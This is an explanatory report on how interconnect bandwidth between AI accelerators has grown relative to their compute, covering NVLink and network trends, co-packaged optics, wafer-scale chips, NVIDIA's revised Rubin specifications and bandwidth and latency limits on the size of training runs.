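# How fast the links between AI chips have grown compared with the chips' computing power

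## How are AI chips connected, and what sets the speed of the links?

Companies train large AI models on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A large training run uses tens of thousands of these chips for months, and they exchange data over electrical and optical links throughout. The run's speed therefore depends on both the chips and the links. How far the links have fallen behind the chips' computing power affects how large a training run can become and whether governments can usefully restrict chips by their bandwidth.

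Training a frontier model takes many chips because a single chip is too slow and has too little memory. Engineers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) puts the largest run at the time at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. One chip that sustains 400 trillion FLOP/s (400 TFLOP/s) would need nearly 8,000 years for that, while about 32,000 such chips would need three months. According to *Next Generation CEI-448G Framework* (Liu, Tracy and colleagues, 2025), frontier models also no longer fit in the memory of a single accelerator, so their parameters must be split across several.

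A chip's FLOP/s figure means little without its precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Using fewer bits raises the peak rate and reduces the number of bytes to send.

### What the chips send each other

In each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens (fragments of text), a backward pass computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust each parameter), and an update adjusts the parameters. Developers can split this work among chips by dividing the batch, dividing each layer across its width, placing different layers on different chips, or placing different sub-networks of a layer on different chips. Each method creates different traffic between the chips.

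In data parallelism, every chip, or group of chips, holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch's tokens. The copies produce different gradients, so before the update the chips must add them together and every chip must receive the total. This exchange is called an all-reduce, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the minimum communication it requires by counting messages. Suppose N chips hold one number each. At least N − 1 messages must pass before any chip can hold the full sum, because every other chip's number has to reach it, directly or through other chips. The remaining N − 1 chips then need at least one more message each, which brings the minimum to 2(N − 1) messages. For each number in the gradient, a chip therefore receives an average of at least 2(N − 1)/N numbers, which is one for two chips and close to two for many. Known algorithms reach this minimum,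 and only switches that do the adding themselves can beat it, by a factor of about two.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer across chips, so each chip computes only partial sums of the layer's outputs, called activations. The chips must all-reduce these sums layer after layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and little can proceed until the sums arrive. Pipeline parallelism puts much less traffic on the links because each chip holds a group of consecutive layers, passes on only the last layer's activations, and receives the matching gradients in the backward pass. However, chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains.

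In some models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Expert parallelism spreads these experts over different chips, so each token's activations must travel to the right chips and back at each layer that has experts. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, call the two trips "dispatch" and "combine". In both, every chip may have to send data to every other chip.

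### Scale-up and scale-out

Because these kinds of traffic differ so much, builders of AI clusters use two networks. The scale-up network connects a small group of chips, called the scale-up domain, with the fastest links available. According to Liu and colleagues, a domain now has about 100 accelerators in one rack, connected mostly by copper. For example, NVIDIA's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs over links called NVLink. The scale-out network uses InfiniBand or Ethernet to connect these domains into a cluster of 100,000 chips or more. It spans a whole data centre on optical fibre and gives each chip about a tenth of the scale-up bandwidth. Delay matters in both networks, and the longest delays matter most, because a synchronised step ends only when the slowest transfer has arrived.

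Comparisons between the two networks often go wrong because suppliers quote their speeds differently. NVIDIA lists fourth-generation NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per GPU, counting both directions. Network suppliers quote a port's speed in gigabits per second (Gb/s) and count one direction, so a 400 Gb/s port carries 50 GB/s each way. NVLink carries 450 GB/s each way, nine times as much as the port. Using the advertised 900 GB/s would double that ratio to eighteen.

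A chip's compute-to-bandwidth ratio is its peak FLOP/s divided by its interconnect bandwidth in bytes per second. It is the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to exchange one byte. A chip with a higher ratio needs jobs that do more arithmetic per byte exchanged to keep it busy.

### A worked example

When a model with 7 billion parameters is trained by data parallelism with 16-bit gradients, the gradients take up 14 GB. Each chip receives about twice that, 28 GB, in the all-reduce. The transfer takes 0.56 seconds through a 400 Gb/s network port and 0.06 seconds over fourth-generation NVLink.

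For each token, training needs one multiply-and-add per parameter in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or six FLOP per parameter in total. If each chip handles 8,192 tokens per step, it must do 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which takes 0.86 seconds at 400 TFLOP/s. The chip can send the gradients of the later layers while it is still working on the earlier ones, so even the slow network's 0.56 seconds of communication can overlap with the computation. The margin is thin because gradients appear only during the backward pass, which lasts about 0.57 seconds.

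A chip three times as fast on the same network cuts the arithmetic to 0.29 seconds, but the transfer still takes 0.56 seconds. The step is therefore at best 1.5 times as fast as before, and the new chip is idle for about half of it.

The model's size doesn't affect this comparison, because arithmetic and gradient traffic both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Training requires 1.5 FLOP per byte of traffic for every token that a chip processes in a step, or about 12,300 FLOP per byte at 8,192 tokens. The first chip, at its sustained speed, can do 8,000 FLOP in the time the slow network takes to move one byte, so it stays busy. The faster chip can do 24,000 in that time, so it has to wait for the network. Giving each chip three times as many tokens would restore the balance, but it would also enlarge the batch, and beyond some size a larger batch improves the model little more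 per step.

Tensor parallelism puts a heavier load on the links. Suppose the same model has 32 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, and eight chips share every layer while the group handles eight times as many tokens, so the arithmetic per chip is unchanged. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for a simplified network, each chip then receives about 60 GB of activations per step. The transfer takes 1.2 seconds over the network port, which is longer than the arithmetic itself, and 0.13 seconds over NVLink. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up domain.

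### Lanes, and what holds them back

A link is a bundle of lanes. Each end of a lane has a SerDes (serializer/deserializer), a circuit that turns the chip's parallel data into a stream of bits for one wire pair or fibre, and turns incoming bits back into parallel data. A link's speed is its number of lanes times the speed of each lane. NVIDIA has raised NVLink's total speed per GPU in two ways. From the fourth to the fifth generation, it kept 18 links per GPU and doubled the speed of each, and for the sixth it doubled the number of links.

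The Optical Internetworking Forum (OIF), an industry body, writes many of the specifications for lanes. The dates of first silicon below come from the slides *The Path to 448G in Support of Next Generation AI*, by OIF members Liu, Calvin and colleagues (2025). The cable lengths are the targets in OIF's long-reach specifications.

| Nominal lane speed | First silicon | Copper cable target |
|---|---|---|
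| 25 Gb/s | 2008 | – |
| 50 Gb/s | 2014 | 3 m |
| 100 Gb/s | 2019 | 2 m |
| 200 Gb/s | 2022 | 1 m |
| 400 Gb/s | 2025 (forecast) | undecided |

Lane speed rose eightfold in fourteen years, or about 1.35-fold every two years, and the interval between generations shortened from six years to three. OIF calls the next generation 448G, after its raw bit rate including overhead, and dates the long-reach specification for it to 2026.

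The right-hand column of the table shows one of the drawbacks. Copper weakens a signal more as its frequency rises, and the 200 Gb/s specification already allows a loss of 40 decibels, at which only one ten-thousandth of the power arrives. Since the 50 Gb/s generation, engineers have eased the problem by sending two bits at a time as one of four voltage levels. At 448 Gb/s, that scheme needs frequencies up to 112 gigahertz, but present connectors can carry only about 90, according to Liu and colleagues. Using six or eight levels would keep the signal within that limit. However, the levels would be closer together, so noise would cause more errors, and the stronger error correction needed would add delay.

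Energy use also constrains link speed. According to the OIF framework by Liu and colleagues, bandwidth grew 80-fold between 2010 and 2022, while interconnect power grew 22-fold. Energy per bit therefore fell by a factor of about 3.6, far too little to offset the growth in bandwidth.

Geometry also limits the links. Arithmetic units fill the area of a chip, but its electrical links leave through the edge, which engineers call the shoreline. Doubling the side of a square chip quadruples the area but only doubles the edge. In practice the side can hardly grow, because lithography machines print at most 858 mm² in one exposure. Each new manufacturing process fits more arithmetic into that area, but the shoreline stays the same length, and the analogue parts of a SerDes do not shrink along with the logic. A high-speed SerDes on a 5-nanometre process typically takes up 1 to 3 mm², according to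 *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026).

Designers cannot simply add lanes to make up the difference. Liu and colleagues explain that more lanes need larger packages, connectors and cables, which leave room for fewer accelerators in the rack and so shrink the scale-up domain.

### Co-packaged optics

Light loses very little power travelling through fibre across a data centre, but converting the electrical signal to light is difficult. In an ordinary switch, the signal runs from the switch chip across a circuit board to a pluggable module at the front panel, where a signal processor cleans it up and a laser and modulator turn it into light. Co-packaged optics puts the converter, called an optical engine, in the same package as the chip, which shortens the electrical path from inches to millimetres and removes the need for a separate signal processor. NVIDIA's *Scaling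 AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* reports that this cuts the electrical loss from as much as 22 decibels to about 4, so about 40 per cent of the power gets through instead of less than 1 per cent.

NVIDIA says co-packaged optics cut the power used by each interface from 30 watts to 9. For a port of 1.6 terabits per second, Sun converts this to 18.75 picojoules per bit for pluggable optics and about 5.6 for co-packaged optics. The research firm SemiAnalysis more cautiously estimates a cut of over 50 per cent and says the industry is aiming for 80 per cent. Pluggable modules may close some of this gap. One new 800 Gb/s module without a signal processor uses about 1 picojoule per bit, according to Gazettabyte's *Adtran breaks the 1W barrier with 800G linear pluggable optics*, although its makers leave open whether the approach will work at 200 Gb/s per lane.

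Many of the new optical engines use silicon photonics, the technique of making modulators and light detectors in silicon with ordinary chip production methods. This helps with reliability and cost. But silicon modulators are too slow for a single 400 Gb/s stream, so Liu and colleagues expect co-packaged designs to send several slower streams on different colours of light instead.

Switches with co-packaged optics for the scale-out network reached the market in 2026. In July, NVIDIA was shipping its Spectrum-X Ethernet switch to selected partners and Broadcom was shipping its Bailly switch in limited numbers, according to a TrendForce analysis reported in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. The analysis identified optical-engine yield and packaging capacity as possible bottlenecks. Spectrum-X has since entered full production. In November, the cloud company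 Lambda announced a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs on NVIDIA's co-packaged switches. Lambda measured latency 3.8 per cent lower than with pluggable optics within a rack and 10.1 per cent lower across a larger group of racks, as reported by Rojas (2026) in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*. The co-packaged optics ran at 36°C, compared with 51°C for the pluggable ones. Throughput was identical, so the technology has so far saved power and reduced delay somewhat without increasing the bandwidth of each GPU.

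Co-packaged optics is still mostly a plan for scale-up links, where bandwidth is about ten times as high, and energy use is much of the reason. A GPU with fifth-generation NVLink sends 7.2 terabits per second. With pluggable optics at Sun's figure, the GPU end of those links would draw 135 watts per chip, or nearly 10 kilowatts per 72-GPU rack, and the switch end would draw the same amount. Co-packaging would cut the draw at the GPU end to about 3 kilowatts per rack, but passive copper is still cheaper over a metre or so and needs no conversion between electrical and optical signals.

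Patel and colleagues therefore expect NVIDIA to keep copper inside the rack and use light only between racks, first in a low-volume test system with the Rubin Ultra chip and then with its successor, Feynman. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) dates Feynman to 2028. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the largest Feynman system will be all optical, but Patel and colleagues think the links from GPU to switch will stay copper. Other firms are at the demonstration stage. Lightmatter (2026) showed an accelerator tray and a switch tray with co-packaged optics at an industry summit in October.

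### Wafer-scale chips

Cerebras avoids most links between chips by leaving the silicon joined. Chip makers normally print many copies of a chip on a round wafer and saw them apart. Cerebras keeps 84 of them together, wires them to each other across the lines where the saw would have cut, and sells the resulting 46,225 mm² piece as one processor. The latest version, the WSE-3T, moves 53.5 petabytes per second between its cores. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) compares this with the 260 terabytes per second of NVLink in a whole 72-GPU Rubin rack, a factor of more than 200. The comparison overstates the wafer's advantage because its figure adds up short hops among 900,000 small cores, while the NVLink figure excludes similar traffic inside each GPU.

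The WSE-3's links off the wafer, however, had only 150 GB/s of bandwidth in each direction, a sixth of what one Blackwell GPU has over NVLink. The shoreline is again the limit, and it is more severe here because all 84 sections must be identical for the wiring between them to line up. A SerDes added for the wafer's rim would therefore appear in every section, and most of the copies would sit unused in the interior, leaving holes in the mesh that carries data between the cores. Xie and colleagues calculate that the WSE-3 has 0.17 GB/s per millimetre of edge, about 130 times less than NVIDIA's chips.

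Cerebras advertises a peak of 125 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) for the WSE-3, assuming that the wafer can skip seven of every eight multiplications because they involve zeros. Without that assumption, Xie and colleagues get a more realistic peak of 15.6 PFLOP/s in FP16, which gives a compute-to-bandwidth ratio of about 104,000 FLOP per byte. The WSE-3T, which Cerebras (2026) announced in August, doubles both the computing power and the external bandwidth (to 300 GB/s), so its ratio is the same.

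The speed of the links between wafers doesn't matter while a job fits on one wafer. But a wafer holds only 44 GB of memory, and large models need many wafers. In the worked example, two WSE-3 wafers sharing a batch would each finish their 8,192 tokens in about 0.02 seconds at peak speed, then need 0.09 seconds to exchange gradients. With many wafers, the exchange would take nearly 0.19 seconds. Tensor parallelism across wafers is not feasible. When a model is too big for one wafer, Cerebras uses pipeline parallelism, which sends only activations between wafers. The company presents this as a strength, since the heavy traffic stays on the wafer. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, see it as a constraint. They judge that experts cannot usefully span several wafers, even with the new version's doubled bandwidth and shorter delays.

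Cerebras says its wafer-sized processor already has enough external bandwidth to run language models. Even so, it is working with the optics firm Ranovus on a second wafer, made of photonic components, that would be bonded to the processor so that data could leave through the whole surface instead of the edge. The optics would have to tolerate the processor's heat, and every fibre would have to line up with the wafer, a problem engineers are still working on for ordinary co-packaged chips.

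## Has bandwidth per chip fallen behind peak compute?

The most cited evidence that links have fallen behind comes from *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It estimates that over 20 years, the peak FLOP/s of AI server hardware grew 60,000-fold (3.0-fold every two years), memory bandwidth 100-fold (1.6-fold) and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold (1.4-fold). The ratio of peak compute to interconnect bandwidth therefore rose 2,000-fold, more than doubling every two years.

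The paper is mainly about memory. It revives William Wulf and Sally McKee's 1995 argument that a processor has to wait for data as well as compute with it. Suppose 80 per cent of the data is already on the chip and the other 20 per cent must come from memory. If fetching that 20 per cent takes more than five clock cycles, memory alone limits the speed, and a faster processor would not help. Gholami and colleagues argue that splitting a model across chips does not avoid the problem, because moving data between accelerators is even slower than moving it within one.

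The paper's experiments, however, test only memory. Three older language models ran on an Intel processor, and GPT-2, which generates one token at a time, took much longer than BERT-Base, a model of similar size that processes a whole text at once. The two did about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 had to load far more data from memory. The paper includes no timings of links between chips, so its claim about interconnect growth is based only on the trend line.

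### What goes into the estimate

That trend line covers what the paper calls "different generations of interconnections". NVLink first appeared in 2016, so a 20-year series has to include other kinds of link for the earlier years, such as PCI Express (PCIe), the general-purpose connection between a server's processor and its add-in cards. NVIDIA originally put sixth-generation NVLink at over 14 times the bandwidth of the current PCIe generation. Ending a 20-year series on NVLink instead of PCIe would therefore multiply the two-year growth factor by 1.3, raising it from 1.4 to 1.8.

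The choice of starting point also raises the measured growth in compute. Gholami and colleagues compare later hardware with the R10000, the processor Yann LeCun used in 1998 to train LeNet-5, an early neural network that read handwritten digits. The R10000 was a general-purpose processor, while the later hardware includes chips built for neural networks, so the 60,000-fold rise includes a one-time gain from changing the type of chip. Gholami and colleagues put the peak FLOP/s of today's general-purpose processors at about a tenth of an accelerator's.

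Precision fell from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic over the same period, a change that Gholami and colleagues credit with more than a tenfold increase in computing power. If their compute series includes all of that gain, removing a factor of ten leaves 6,000-fold growth, or 2.4-fold every two years. Removing another factor of ten for the change of chip type would count part of the gain twice, because much of the benefit of 16-bit arithmetic came from matrix circuits that general-purpose processors lacked.

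None of this makes the 3.0 and 1.4 figures wrong as a description of two decades of hardware, but they are a poor guide to how fast the gap between compute and bandwidth is growing now. To measure that, it is better to follow one family of chips with one kind of link, at a fixed precision.

### NVIDIA's chips since 2016

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs provide such a series. The FP16 speeds in the table are for dense computation, in which the chip does not skip multiplications by zero. NVLink bandwidth is the total for both directions.

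| GPU | Year | Dense FP16, TFLOP/s | NVLink, GB/s | FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 21 | 160 | 130 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 300 | 420 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 600 | 520 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 900 | 1,100 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 1,800 | 1,250 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,330 |

The Rubin speeds come from NVIDIA's current specifications, and the bandwidths for the H100 and B200 generations come from its NVLink page. The other speeds are the commonly quoted peaks for each chip's NVLink version. The ratios in the last column and the growth rates below are calculated from these entries.

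NVLink bandwidth has fallen behind peak compute. From the P100 to Rubin, FP16 compute grew about 2.9-fold every two years and NVLink bandwidth about 1.8-fold, so the ratio of compute to bandwidth rose tenfold in ten years. Bandwidth still grew considerably faster than the older estimate of 1.4-fold. Most of the widening happened early, with the step from the P100 to the V100 alone more than tripling the ratio. The V100 was the first of these chips with tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one operation, and they raised FP16 compute sixfold in a year.

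Starting the series after that step gives a much smaller difference between the two rates:

| Period | FP16 compute, growth per two years | NVLink bandwidth, growth per two years |
|---|---|---|
| P100 to Rubin | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| V100 to Rubin | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| A100 to Rubin | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| H100 to Rubin | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The starting point affects the growth rate of compute much more than that of bandwidth. Since the H100, FP16 compute has grown 4.0-fold and bandwidth 3.3-fold, so the ratio of compute to bandwidth has risen by only about a fifth in four years.

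Some of the recent growth in both columns comes from larger packages. The H100 is a single piece of silicon, or die, already near the maximum size. Blackwell and Rubin each join two such dies in one package. The B200 has 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth per die, the same as the H100, so NVIDIA doubled bandwidth per GPU in 2024 without increasing bandwidth per die. Rubin has 1,500 GB/s per die. The second die does not affect the ratio, since it adds computing power as well as links.

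According to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), NVIDIA moved Rubin's link circuits off the main dies onto smaller chiplets beside them. NVIDIA also doubled the number of NVLink switch chips in the rack to 36, because each has the same total bandwidth as its predecessor.

### Which precision to compare

Most of the new computing power now goes to formats with lower precision than FP16. Chu and colleagues compare Rubin with the GB200, a slightly faster version of Blackwell than the B200 in the table. Dense FP4 compute rose 3.5-fold, from 10 to 35 PFLOP/s. They attribute the increase to 224 processing blocks instead of 160, a 25 per cent faster clock, and matrix circuits twice as wide. The wider circuits work only in FP8 and FP4, so FP16 compute rose 1.6-fold, about as much as NVLink bandwidth.

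Comparing the chips at the lowest precision each offers for training therefore gives a very different result. The H100's lowest is FP8, at about 2 PFLOP/s, and Rubin's is FP4, at 35 PFLOP/s. Rubin has about 18 times the H100's compute by this measure, but only 3.3 times its NVLink bandwidth. NVIDIA also advertises 50 PFLOP/s for Rubin in FP4, but that figure assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data, so it shouldn't be compared with dense speeds. Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the chip will reach it in practice.

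The 18-fold figure overstates the strain on the links if the data they carry also shrinks, because a link can send twice as many numbers in FP4 as in FP8. The next table shows how much the gap widened from the H100 to Rubin under three assumptions about what developers do.

| Arithmetic | Data sent | Growth in compute | Growth in numbers sent per second | Widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
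| FP16 on both chips | 16-bit on both | 4.0 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| FP8, then FP4 | 8-bit, then 4-bit | 18 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| FP8, then FP4 | Same precision on both | 18 | 3.3 | 5.3 |

The first row applies to a developer who still trains in FP16. The last applies to one who moves the arithmetic to FP4 but doesn't shrink the traffic, for example by still sending gradients in 16 bits, as in the earlier worked example. Most training that adopts FP4 probably falls between the second and third rows, because some of the traffic is easier to shrink than the rest.

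The gap grows 2.7-fold even in the second row, where the traffic shrinks as fast as the arithmetic, because Rubin has wider low-precision circuits. On the H100, going from FP16 to FP8 doubles the speed and halves the bytes per number, so the chip does the same number of operations for each number it can send. On Rubin, the same change raises the speed 4.4-fold but only halves the bytes per number.

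It is unclear how many developers will move below FP16. Gholami and colleagues described training below 16 bits as difficult, though they saw promise in mixing FP8 with FP16. Chu and colleagues read Rubin's design as a bet by NVIDIA that most training and inference (running a finished model) will move to FP8 and FP4. According to a guess in the technical write-up *Vera Rubin NVL72*, most unadapted software will run only 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on the previous rack. The FP16 comparison better reflects what users of that software will see.

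### The cut to Rubin's bandwidth

The Rubin row of the first table uses specifications that NVIDIA lowered in late October 2026. NVIDIA's June datasheet, which marked all the specifications as preliminary, listed 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, double Blackwell's. NVIDIA then cut this by one sixth, to 3.0 TB/s, and lowered memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s, but left the listed compute per GPU unchanged. Total NVLink bandwidth for a 72-GPU rack fell from 260 to 216 TB/s, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

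At 3.6 TB/s, Rubin would have had a ratio of 1,110 FLOP per byte in FP16, almost the same as the H100's. The cut therefore accounts for nearly all of the increase in the FP16 ratio since 2022.

In *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, Amir (2026) described the change as a quiet edit to the specification sheet. NVIDIA then explained it to the news site Wccftech. According to TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), a company representative said the earlier figures were preliminary design targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. The representative added that outside benchmarks had already used the production specifications, so their results did not need revising.

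The explanation does not specify what fell short. Chu and colleagues had already reported in February that memory suppliers were struggling to reach 22 TB/s and expected early shipments to come in closer to 20 TB/s. NVIDIA had raised that target from 13 TB/s, partly to catch up with a rival AMD chip. For NVLink, the cause is unclear. If Rubin still uses all 36 of its links, each now carries about 83 GB/s in both directions combined, compared with 100 GB/s for a Blackwell link. NVIDIA would then have doubled the number of links but made each one slower.

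TecStudio also reported small cuts to training compute, from 280 to 270 PFLOP/s in FP4 and from 140 to 130 PFLOP/s in FP8. The old values match the June datasheet's figures for the eight-GPU Rubin server. PCWPlus found the compute of the 72-GPU rack unchanged, and NVIDIA's current page still lists 35 PFLOP/s for a single GPU, so the cuts appear to apply only to the smaller system.

### Bandwidth between racks

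The scale-out network has grown somewhat faster than NVLink. NVIDIA's DGX-1, an eight-GPU server from 2016, had 50 Gb/s of InfiniBand bandwidth per GPU in each direction. Systems built on the A100 typically had 200 Gb/s, and those built on the H100 had 400 Gb/s. The later Blackwell GB300 racks have 800 Gb/s and Rubin racks have 1,600 Gb/s, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72*. Bandwidth per GPU has therefore risen 32-fold in ten years, doubling about every two years.

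Network bandwidth per chip grew more slowly than FP16 compute until the H100, and has grown at about the same rate since. Counting both directions, as in the NVLink table, the ratio of compute to bandwidth rose from about 1,700 FLOP per byte for the P100 in the DGX-1 to about 9,900 for the H100, and is 10,000 for Rubin. At lower precision, the gap has widened for the network too, by a factor of 2.2 if the data sent also uses the smaller number format and 4.4 if it does not.

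NVIDIA's revised specifications seem to show a further increase in Rubin's network bandwidth, from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s per GPU in both directions together. This may only be a change in what NVIDIA counts. Each tray of four GPUs has its main network cards and a separate processor, BlueField-4, that handles storage and security traffic. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* gives 1.6 Tb/s per GPU for the main cards and 800 Gb/s for the BlueField-4. Divided among four GPUs, the BlueField-4's bandwidth is 200 Gb/s each way, or 0.05 TB/s in both directions together, which exactly matches the increase. Gradients would normally travel through the main cards, so 1.6 Tb/s each way remains the better figure for training.

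The latest doubling of network bandwidth per GPU also came without a faster network card. Rubin's cards run at 800 Gb/s, like the GB300's, but NVIDIA fits two per GPU instead of one. A company that needs more bandwidth between racks can in principle buy more cards, optical modules and switch ports, as long as the GPU can feed them. NVLink is harder to extend because the GPU has limited room along its edge for connections.

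## How far do bandwidth and latency limit the size of a training run?

A developer who wants a larger training run without a longer wait has to add chips, and each chip then gets a smaller piece of the work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled three-month runs on H100 nodes. They estimated that a run could reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP before the chips spent much of their time waiting for data, and that a run larger than about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP could not finish in that time.

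### Why smaller pieces need more communication

Nearly all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. Each multiplication can be pictured as a block whose three sides are the number of tokens in the batch and the two dimensions of a weight matrix. The block's volume represents the arithmetic, and the area of its faces represents the data that chips must exchange. Splitting the block among eight chips, into pieces half as long on each side, gives each chip an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the traffic, so the traffic per operation doubles.

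Developers slow this rise by splitting the work along every dimension at once. Falcon-180B's developers used 4,096 GPUs to train 64 copies of the model, each with eight pipeline stages and eight-way tensor parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Even with a good mix of these methods, utilization eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the size of a bandwidth-limited cluster therefore makes it only about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast.

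Each chip's share of the work would not shrink if the batch grew as fast as the cluster, but increasing the batch beyond the critical batch size is no longer worthwhile because the gradient is already accurate enough. In a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier work, a step at the critical batch size achieves half the improvement of a step with an infinitely large batch.

Depth is the other obstacle, because a model's layers must run in order. Giving each layer its own pipeline stage spreads the work, but keeping all the stages busy requires splitting the batch into about twice as many slices as there are stages. For a given batch size, more layers therefore mean smaller slices. How easily a model can be spread over many chips depends on the ratio of batch size to number of layers, and a wide, shallow model with a large batch is the easiest to spread.

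### The largest efficient run

The model turns these constraints into a formula. It treats a whole node as one large chip and counts multiply-accumulates, each of which is one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Suppose a node holds a square piece, d' numbers wide, of each of a layer's two weight matrices. For every slice of b' tokens, it performs 6d'²b' multiply-accumulates and receives 8d'b' numbers from other nodes. The two take equal time when

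d' = 4C/(3B)

where C is the node's peak speed in multiply-accumulates per second and B is its network bandwidth in numbers per second, counting one direction. With narrower pieces, the node waits for the network.

The slice b' has a minimum too, because the node must read and update its running gradients in memory for every slice. That minimum is C divided by the memory bandwidth in one direction. Together, the two minimums cap the number of nodes that can work efficiently on a given model. The remaining step uses the Chinchilla rule, which says that a model makes the best use of compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the largest efficient run is then

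T = (1/960) × (b/L × Ct/(d'²b'))²

where b is the number of tokens in a batch, L is the number of layers and t is the duration in seconds. T is in multiply-accumulates, so it must be doubled to give FLOP.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a three-month run. For an eight-GPU H100 node, d' is 26,400 and b' is 591, which gives a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Such a run would train a model with about 12 trillion parameters on roughly 2.4 million GPUs.

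In the formula, both d' and b' grow with C, so the limit rises with the fourth power of network bandwidth and falls with the fourth power of compute. Doubling a chip's speed without changing its network or memory would cut the limit to one-sixteenth. This is why the H100's limit is slightly lower than the A100's limit of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

A more detailed simulation, which searches for the best way to split each run, gives similar results. Its limit is the run size at which model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak FLOP/s used for the model's own arithmetic, drops below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. The next table shows the limits for H100s with various hypothetical improvements. Sparse models are those divided into experts.

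| Hardware | Dense models, FLOP | Sparse models, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 nodes as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed and delays cut tenfold | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and delays cut tenfold | 9 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³² |

For dense models, increasing bandwidth alone raises the limit on training run size 20-fold, and reducing latency alone raises it fivefold. Doing both raises it 2,500-fold, because when only one improves, the other soon becomes the bottleneck.

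Batch size is the most uncertain input. The baseline assumes the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training compute. If it grows about as the cube root, as researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found, the simulated limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. Epoch AI reports that another published rule gives a limit of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

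*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta trained a 126-layer model with batches of 16 million tokens, compared with the roughly 9 million that the baseline rule gives for a run of that size. Using Llama 3's batch size and depth in the formula would raise the limit tenfold. However, one developer's choice does not establish the critical batch size, and the formula squares any error in that size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimates are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

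### The latency wall

A developer short of bandwidth can still buy more chips and accept lower utilization. But latency, the minimum time that even a tiny transfer or calculation takes, limits the size of a training run however many chips the developer adds.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even the smallest matrix multiplications took at least about 4.5 microseconds on an A100. They allow about the same time for the network, which brings the total to 9 microseconds. Each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one after another. A model with 120 layers therefore needs at least 4.3 milliseconds per step, so about 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of roughly 360 trillion parameters. This would take about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is the largest run that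 can finish in three months under these assumptions.

Delays start to reduce chip utilization at a smaller scale, about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. For runs between the two limits, the developer has to choose a pipeline schedule that finishes each step as soon as possible but leaves many chips idle.

Latency hardly matters in current runs. One of Falcon-180B's matrix multiplications took about a millisecond on each GPU, more than a hundred times the assumed delay. But hardware makers have found latency hard to reduce, and according to Epoch AI it has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Cutting the total delay tenfold would raise the limit latency sets on the size of a run a hundredfold, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could cut it further. The 10 per cent that Lambda saved with co-packaged optics would raise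 the limit by less than a quarter.

### Larger scale-up domains

Larger scale-up domains ease the bandwidth limit but do not change the latency wall. The formula treats a domain as one chip, so doubling the number of GPUs in a domain, all linked at full NVLink speed, quadruples the largest efficient run.

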